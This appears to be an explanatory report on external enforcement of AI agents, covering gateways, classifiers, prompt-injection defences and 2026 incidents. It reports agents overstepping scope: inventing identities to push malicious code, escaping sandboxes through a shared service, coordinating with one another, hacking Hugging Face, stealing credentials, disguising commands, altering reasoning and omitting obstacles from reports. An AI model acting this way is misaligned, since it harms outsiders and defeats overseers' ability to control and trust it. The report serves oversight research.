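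A gateway can record where information came from. The design in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) keeps a graph of which files derive from which others and who has access to each. When that record is incomplete, it returns "unknown" rather than treating the action as permitted. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), one monitor built on such a graph raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%, but the general problem remains unsolved. If three harmless facts together reveal a secret takeover, the graph can show that a message draws on all three, but the gateway will block the message only if someone has already forbidden that combination.

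Even a simple rule like "no sending after reading" does what the company wants only if its definition of "sending" includes every way the program can send something, as Schneider points out. *Tether* (2026) shows that a rule's precision also depends on the agent's tools. One of its rules forbids uploading a file copied from any server on a list unless the agent has since rewritten the file. The rule can name copying and writing directly if the agent has a separate tool for each, but it becomes an approximation if the agent uses a general command line, because each action then reaches the monitor as a string of text.

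Narrower permissions therefore make rules easier to write, but someone still has to choose the permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a study in which leading AI models tried to work out which permissions a task required. They left out some necessary permissions and granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitors as the best available combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but finds that their guarantees cover only one or a few steps. It reports no known system that reliably extends safety from individual actions to whole tasks at scale.

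### Fixed rules and model-based checks

Some conditions cannot be checked by a fixed rule. In one of Ray's examples, an assistant must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check exactly whether the recipient is on the list, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal data takes judgement, and in practice another AI model often makes that decision.

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request but catches nothing its author left out. A model-based check can catch cases that nobody listed, but it also misses some violations and blocks some legitimate actions. Making it stricter reduces the first error and increases the second. Ray shows that the information available to a check determines the best possible trade-off between the two. Several checks may come closer to that limit than one bad check does, but they can't get past it if they all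 use the same information. Better information, such as the order that a payment is supposed to match, can improve the limit itself.

Because unauthorised attempts are usually rare, wrongful blocks can outnumber correct ones even when a check has a low error rate. If ten of 10,000 actions are unauthorised, a check that misses 1% of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones will block about ten unauthorised actions and a hundred legitimate ones. Only about one block in eleven would be correct.

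Some refusals help the agent do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which fixed checks improved both safety and task success because they stopped the agent from making a change that would have ruined the task.

A company with several warning signals can refuse an action if any one of them fires, or add them into a weighted score and refuse if the score reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii compared the two methods on 174 constructed cases of an AI agent writing software. With weights and a threshold from a published example, the score let through 56 of the 63 planted faults that it should have blocked. After its settings were tuned with hindsight, the score gave the same result as refusing on any single signal in every case. Under the conditions of the test, the two methods agree only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so any one signal is enough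 to refuse.

Zabolotnii then had a model from another company write 124 new cases without seeing the checks. The stricter method and the tuned score both let through 35 of 79 planted faults, because neither had a detector for what was wrong. The cases are synthetic, so the 44% miss rate is weak evidence about failure rates in real use. But the result is a useful warning that when fixed rules are precise on the cases they cover, people can overlook how many cases fall outside them.

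### What a small miss rate adds up to

Return to the 10,000 actions, and suppose that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an unauthorised attempt. Without a check, the company should expect ten violations. A check that misses 1% of attempts cuts this to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

> 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.01)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

That is a hundredfold reduction in expected violations, but there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one violation gets through. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

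| 10,000 actions, ten unauthorised attempts expected | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Check misses 1%, one try per attempt | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Same check, up to five tries per attempt | 0.49 | 39% |
| Same check, one try, but it always misses one attempt in five because it shares the agent's mistake | 2.08 | 88% |

The third row allows for an agent that tries again after a refusal. The agent need not be hostile, since persistence is part of what makes agents useful. With five independent tries, each attempt has a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance of success. Independence matters because a fixed rule given the same facts refuses an identical request every time, while a model-based check may vary in its answers.

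Zabolotnii's design limits retries by giving each action a retry budget. Once the agent has used it up, the action has to go to a person, wait or stop. With a maximum of two tries, the chance of at least one violation is about 18%. Ray notes that a refusal changes what an agent does next, so an error rate measured on recordings of an agent without a gateway may not hold once the gateway is in place.

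In the last row, the agent and the check make some of the same mistakes. Suppose a false invoice misleads the agent, and the check is a similar model that reads the same invoice. The invoice may well mislead the check too. The relevant miss rate is therefore the one for this agent's own attempts, which can be far higher than the rate on a general test set. If the check misses two of the ten attempts for this reason and 1% of the other eight, the company should expect 2 + 0.08 = 2.08 violations.

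A second check of the same kind would barely help if it shared the first one's blind spot, reducing 2.08 only to about 2.0. If its errors were independent, it would reduce the 0.1 in the second row to 0.001. The one in five is an assumption for the arithmetic, and tests would have to establish how far similar models fail together. Still, the calculation gives a reason to pair a model-based check with something that fails differently, such as a £500 limit, which holds however convincing the invoice is.

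Such a limit also caps the cost of a missed violation. With 0.1 expected violations, each costing at most £500, the expected loss is at most £50.

### Leaving the rest to people

Actions that neither a rule nor a classifier can settle usually go to a person for approval. If the finance manager reviews only the actions the check has blocked, she can release the hundred legitimate ones, but she'll never see the unauthorised one it missed. To catch that one, she has to review a whole category, such as every payment to a new supplier, including those the check allowed.

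She also needs the right evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that highlighting the recipient is enough when the recipient is the problem. When the harm comes from a combination of steps, she has to see the earlier steps too. For the twentieth payment of £499, that means the previous nineteen. Zabolotnii would require a qualified reviewer who can answer before a deadline. If there isn't one, the action waits or stops.

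None of this makes her judgement reliable. Kurady and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers relied too heavily on automated recommendations, and like any other check, she will miss some errors. If her screen shows the agent's summary of the invoice, she may repeat the agent's mistake, so the screen should take the amounts, payees and earlier payments from the gateway's records.

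## How well do AI agents police themselves, and how much do external checks add?

The calculations above assumed that one action in 1,000 is an unauthorised attempt. Nobody knows the real rate for an agent that pays invoices. The closest evidence comes from hacking exercises in which testers remove outside controls to see what a model does without them.

### Agents with little to stop them

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are external filters that normally block hacking. Without these filters, the agents had little except their own training to keep them inside the exercise.

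According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The agent researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

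One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. The ten runs were therefore not independent, which makes "about a fifth" a shaky estimate even for this exercise. OpenAI (2026) describes a smaller case, in which Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Sol also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the server did not work as intended.

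The agents' instructions were partly to blame. They listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not say how the agents could use the internet. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But other agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

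Follow-up experiments in October tested whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real people for part of the test. AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far and let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited this summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. It also wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse, whereas ordinary confusion should produce some of each mistake. AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

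When Anthropic replayed the GitHub attack, Mythos 5 began it in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models in similar conditions, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Each replay started from a chosen point partway through the original run, so 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack someone during a new task. The gap between models is more informative because it suggests that a developer's training strongly affects what a model does in the same position.

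### One model, two reputations

AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and published the results in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Language models simulated the whole environment, so none of Astra's actions reached a real computer or person. The testers again switched off the cyber classifiers.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. AISI then tightened the instructions by listing the local systems that Astra could attack and ruling out everything else. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, this reduced the behaviour substantially,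 but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The invoice company's gateway would avoid this mistake because it checks a database for the manager's approval, regardless of what the agent has concluded.

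OpenAI's own results put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results may be right, since the tests differed, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would have had a very different view of Astra from one who saw only AISI's. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published safety assessment, says that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

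| Test | How often agents overstepped | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 | Classifiers off, internet open, some tasks misconfigured |
| AISI, simulation | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% of runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: 0% | Classifiers off, every response simulated |
| Anthropic, replays of the GitHub attack | Mythos 5: 83%; three other models: 0–13% | Started partway through a run |
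| OpenAI, authorised-target test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% | The developer's test of its own models |

None of these percentages estimates how often an agent will overstep in an office. A hacking exercise requires behaviour that would be misconduct almost anywhere else, and an agent has more reason to look for a way around the rules on a very hard task than when handling an ordinary invoice. Each AISI figure also covers a whole run of many steps, so it cannot replace the rate of 1 in 1,000 per action used earlier. Customers also normally get these models with the classifiers on.

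Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that detects it is in a simulation might attack more often because nobody can get hurt, or less often because it is probably being evaluated, so the attack rate outside simulations could be higher or lower than the measured rate. AISI concluded from the transcripts and the earlier incidents only that Astra could possibly attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

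Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example here of self-certification working as its supporters hope, since the developer's own tests kept a model off the market. It is also a reason not to assume that each new version will respect its limits better than the last.

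### The case for self-policing

In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, agents took no unsanctioned action of the kind AISI catalogued, even though nobody had written a rule against inventing identities to deceive a volunteer programmer. AISI had not expected this behavior, so it would probably have left it off a list of prohibitions. A well-trained model can decline an action that its operators never thought to forbid. The duplicate $9,000 bill from the start of this comparison is a milder case of the same kind.

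Training also seems to reduce the number of attempts. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists prompt injection much better. Financial Express reports that Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

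The developer measured its own product, but there is no obvious reason to dismiss the results. If an agent makes half as many unauthorised attempts, any gateway has half as many to catch. So a company with a good gateway still benefits from a better-behaved agent, unless the remaining attempts are the ones the gateway is worst at catching.

The Mythos 5 experiments are the main evidence against relying on training alone. Telling an agent the rule helps if the agent doesn't know it, and Astra did improve when AISI spelled out the scope. But Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack even though it had the relevant facts and could state that the attack would do harm, so more information about the rules would not have fixed the problem.

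It is also unclear whether self-policing is improving with each release. The system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. In thezvi's judgement, flat scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to become harder. The omissions are a practical concern for managers who rely on an agent's account of what it did.

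The effectiveness of an external check also depends on what it inspects. Many developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's tests of fairly long reasoning, Astra followed instructions to alter that reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. A gateway would still have received every call, but a monitor that depends on the reasoning would have had nothing to read.

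### What the benchmarks test

Most controlled comparisons of agents with and without external checks concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an invoice or email. Surapani and colleagues class it as a variant of the confused deputy problem, because the agent follows the planted instructions with the user's authority.

The usual test is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as email and banking, and 629 test cases in which the agent meets a planted instruction. Researchers measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often the planted instruction succeeds. They need both measures because a gateway that refuses everything would stop every attack but also keep the agent from completing any tasks.

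CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

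If the invoice agent worked this way, a false line in a bill could not add a payment to the program, because the model that wrote the program would never have seen the bill. The line could still supply a fraudster's account number unless the company had a policy that account numbers must come from its supplier file.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, against 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but hostile text can still make a summary misleading.

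The performance loss can be much larger when the agent has to look before it can plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. The planning model has to prepare for what might appear without seeing it. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Attackers could still arrange the screen to steer the agent onto the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. A company could avoid some of the performance loss by giving its agent a payment tool with fixed fields instead of a bank's website.

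*Programmable Privilege Control for LLM Agents* (Shi et al., 2025) proposed Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments without changing how the agent plans. For the invoice agent, a rule could allow payments only to known suppliers and only up to $10,000. The first version of the paper reported that hand-written rules cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. A revised version reported 0%, with little effect on the agent's ordinary work.

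These low figures may partly reflect easy tests. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar and colleagues put simple filters between the agent and its tools and stopped nearly all attacks on four benchmarks, including AgentDojo. They concluded that the benchmarks had weak attacks, faulty measures of success and programming errors. Progent's rules can still help, since a limit on who gets paid works however clever the injected text is. But a fall from 41.2% to zero on AgentDojo doesn't show that the rules would work as well against an attacker who has studied them.

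AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), comes closer to restraining the agent itself. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. The rules prevented unsafe execution by code-writing agents in more than 90% of cases and stopped every hazardous action in tests of household robots. In simulations, they made self-driving cars comply fully with the traffic laws tested. Checking a rule took milliseconds.

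| External layer | Test | Effect on violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Guaranteed limits on actions and data flows | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% undefended; nearly three times the tokens |
| CaMeL for computer use | OSWorld | Similar limits, but attackers can still steer the agent between planned branches | Kept at most 57% of leading models' performance |
| Progent | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, later to 0% | Little loss of ordinary work reported; someone has to write the rules |
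| AgentSpec | Code, household-robot and driving tasks | Prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous robot actions | Milliseconds per check; someone has to write the rules |

Resisting an outside attacker is a different test from restraining an agent that oversteps unprompted. CaMeL's division of labour works because it treats the user's request as trusted and everything the agent reads later as untrusted. In AISI's exercise, no attacker had planted an instruction. The agent came up with the idea of attacking GitHub while trying to finish its task, so keeping hostile text away from the planning model would not have removed the idea.

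Rules about actions apply in both situations. A network rule that let AISI's agents download from GitHub but not post there would have blocked the malicious submission, whoever had the idea. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to these exercises, along with monitoring that can block actions as they happen. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems, and the agents did their damage through the one route AISI had deliberately left open.

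### What enforcement costs

Delay is the smallest measured drawback of fixed rules. The prototype that Fatmi tested could process 7,800 actions a minute, and when 500 requests were waiting on one human approval, half of them received the answer within 2.1 milliseconds of its arrival. That figure excludes the wait for the person to answer, which will usually be far longer than all the other delays combined.

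Writing the rules is harder. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues counted 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools can act on something instead of just reading it. A company will use only a few, but each needs rules about its arguments, and an update to the tool can make those rules wrong.

Language models can draft rules, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Its rules for self-driving cars kept the cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. A company that let a model write its payment rules would still need someone to look for missing rules, which are hard to spot because they produce no refusals.

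The alternative is to ask a person. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user for permission before running most commands or changing files. In a March 2026 post on the product's new auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The company worries about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

The 93% approval rate could reflect careful review, since a careful reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all were reasonable. But refusals are rare, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. The GitHub maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code was in a better position, with one submission to examine rather than dozens in an afternoon, for a project the maintainer knew well.

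Limiting what an agent can reach, and letting it act within those limits without asking, can reduce the number of approval requests. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that restricts which files the agent can change and which internet addresses it can contact. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Auto mode goes further by having another AI model, a classifier, make many of the user's decisions. Anthropic built auto mode partly because the agent had sometimes overstepped without any attacker involved. It once deleted shared copies of code after misunderstanding an instruction, and another time it tried to change a live database. The classifier reviews actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't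 argue the classifier into approving an action, and hostile text in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly.

Anthropic's tests of this classifier are the most relevant to the invoice company, because they include real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

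The classifier works in two stages. The quick first stage alone missed about 7% of the real cases of overstepping and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic added a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which cut wrong refusals by a factor of about twenty but more than doubled the misses. If ten in 10,000 actions were unauthorised, as assumed earlier, the full system would stop about eight of them, along with about forty legitimate ones.

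In many of the misses, the classifier recognised that an action was risky but found something resembling approval in the conversation and did not check whether it covered that action. Astra made a similar mistake with the automated reply in AISI's simulation. A fixed rule can prevent this mistake for payments, because the manager's approval names the payee and the amount. A request to "clean up" does not specify which files may be deleted, so somebody has to interpret it.

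When auto mode refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and involve the user. Letting the agent try another method keeps most false alarms from interrupting the user, and the caps limit repeated attempts.

The 17% figure is based on about nine missed cases out of 52, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also built the agent, the classifier and the test, so the check is external but not independent. Still, stopping roughly five in six such actions is a large improvement over having nothing that can block the agent. For an action that the company could never reverse, one miss in six would be too many, and the sandbox or a fixed limit would have to prevent it.

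## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about who ran the checks?

Anthropic's classifier sits outside the agent it checks, but Anthropic runs both. OpenAI had a similar arrangement in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test in a closed environment, and Hugging Face had no part in it. OpenAI had built the controls meant to keep the agents in that environment, monitored the agents, and decided whether the test should continue.

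The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the classifiers it uses in the versions customers get. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access but could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Agents exploited flaws in that service to get onto the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work alone.

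An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 tasks that none of its models had solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

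OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But treating each agent's chance of escaping as independent would have produced a badly wrong estimate, because one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

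The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

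### From the first warning to the first stop

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, apart from the number of agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs reached the internet through the shared service and left messages there | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
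| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought the shared service down | Responders found that it was compromised, and OpenAI took it offline |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | The evaluations continued |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded |
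| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | OpenAI linked the two incidents and told Hugging Face |

### The route around the network controls

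On 9 July an agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the shared service, which had its own connection. The controls had worked for the request that reached them, but the environment lacked complete mediation. Similarly, the payment gateway could block the $48,000 bill and the agent could then use the office-supplies system to send the money.

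Enforcement was even weaker for the rule that agents should work alone. OpenAI had an expectation about how agents would behave on the shared service, but no control enforced it. Many workloads used the same login to the service, and in May agents left their first messages there using the ordinary permissions that this login gave them.

After the outage in July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew about. It brought a rebuilt service online on 6 July, but agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI responded again on 20 July, first blocking the research environment's access to the service and then removing the service from that environment completely. It could presumably have removed the service two weeks earlier, though evaluations that needed new software packages would have had to wait.

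### Warnings that did not stop the work

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The most telling of these is the alert on 27 June, because the responders understood much of what was happening. They worked out that agents in a hacking evaluation were using the shared service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before and kept it until 5 July.

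OpenAI hasn't explained the advice in detail. One plausible reason for it is that the agents were supposed to hack, so an alarm about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. A company that runs such tests needs a way to tell the intended attack from an attack on the test itself, and an alert about scanning isn't enough to do that.

Information also did not reach everyone who needed it. One team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, and the responders had seen the message board on 27 June. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant, according to OpenAI. They responded to a compromised server by closing the holes they had found, reporting one flaw to the software's maker, and letting the evaluations resume. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*,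 OpenAI writes that it first saw even the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue, and only later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Everyone who could have stopped the run worked for OpenAI, which wanted the results. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not settled in June. That does not prove that anyone put the results ahead of safety, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that they did. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. No court has tested the claim.

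The alert that did lead to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own store. Some belonged to the security tool that had raised the alert. Agents with those credentials may have been close to altering the tool, and Anderson's concept of a reference monitor requires that the monitor be protected from tampering.

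### The affected outsider acted first

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an AI agent system carried out from end to end. The company says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, but it did not yet know whose agents they were.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had seen OpenAI's address in its own investigation.

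The attorney general alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July came before the company's message to Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face had told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI's tool raised the alert on 19 July when it detected unusual use of OpenAI's own accounts, after the agents had turned to the company's own network. It had not detected the attack on Hugging Face. A company naturally monitors what it stands to lose. The GitHub maintainer who refused malicious code from one of the UK institute's test agents was also an outsider protecting something of their own.

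Hugging Face's defences were fully independent of OpenAI, but the agents still got through them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes two flaws that Hugging Face found in its software for processing datasets. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking benchmarks.

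### Would the customers' safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour. The claim matters to any company that buys an agent, and it involves several separate tests.

The most impressive figure is a more than hundredfold drop in the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure, which OpenAI found when it reran the evaluation with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. It reports a similar drop with the prompt and software from Codex, its coding agent, and calls those experiments preliminary. But a system prompt is a set of instructions, so much of the improvement may come from agents policing themselves better. A hundredfold drop among those 700 agents would also still leave seven that compromise infrastructure, and each could tell the others what it had found.

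OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on recordings of the incident. In this system, a second model checks each tool call that needs extra permissions before the call runs, and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. This is closer to runtime enforcement, but recordings can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal, and these agents were unusually persistent.

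OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. That test somewhat favoured the monitors, because OpenAI had improved their detection of this kind of behaviour while investigating the same incident. A page is also only a warning. A day would have been more than enough for the responders of 19 July, who took five and a half hours, but it would have made no difference if staff had again advised that the run could continue.

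Only OpenAI has tested these claims. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims, investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI limited them to examining 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. It could also remove non-public information from their text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. To review about 1,300 transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

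OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records of tool calls affected the logs its monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Both may be true if OpenAI keeps another set of logs. Even then, an investigator working from the transcripts has to know which parts to believe.

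METR has since called for independent investigations with a wider scope. The Decoder reports that these would trace misbehaviour back to the training that reinforced it and assess whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

In October METR and Redwood published a separate review, for which each had sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that people who had not built the monitoring could find flaws in it within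 three weeks, but it does not refute OpenAI's claim about July, because the researchers were testing something else.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public learned little of the detail because the reviewers had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

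### The pauses and the later incidents

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. It also paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued.

OpenAI also published new rules for responders. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that a severe alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the default had been to let the run continue unless somebody made a case for stopping it.

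The rule soon had a rough test on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. If so, detection had improved greatly since July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before the first stop, but stopping had improved much less. Perhaps OpenAI did not class the alert as severe. The complaint also alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically, and in August OpenAI had said it was still building automatic shutdown.

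Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided on a second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found keys to Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

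| Incident | Control in place | Who ran the control | Who found the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Sandbox without direct internet access | OpenAI | Hugging Face, on its own systems; later OpenAI, on its own network |
| US government websites, summer | The agents' instructions | OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed several cases; Transluce reported a further attempt |
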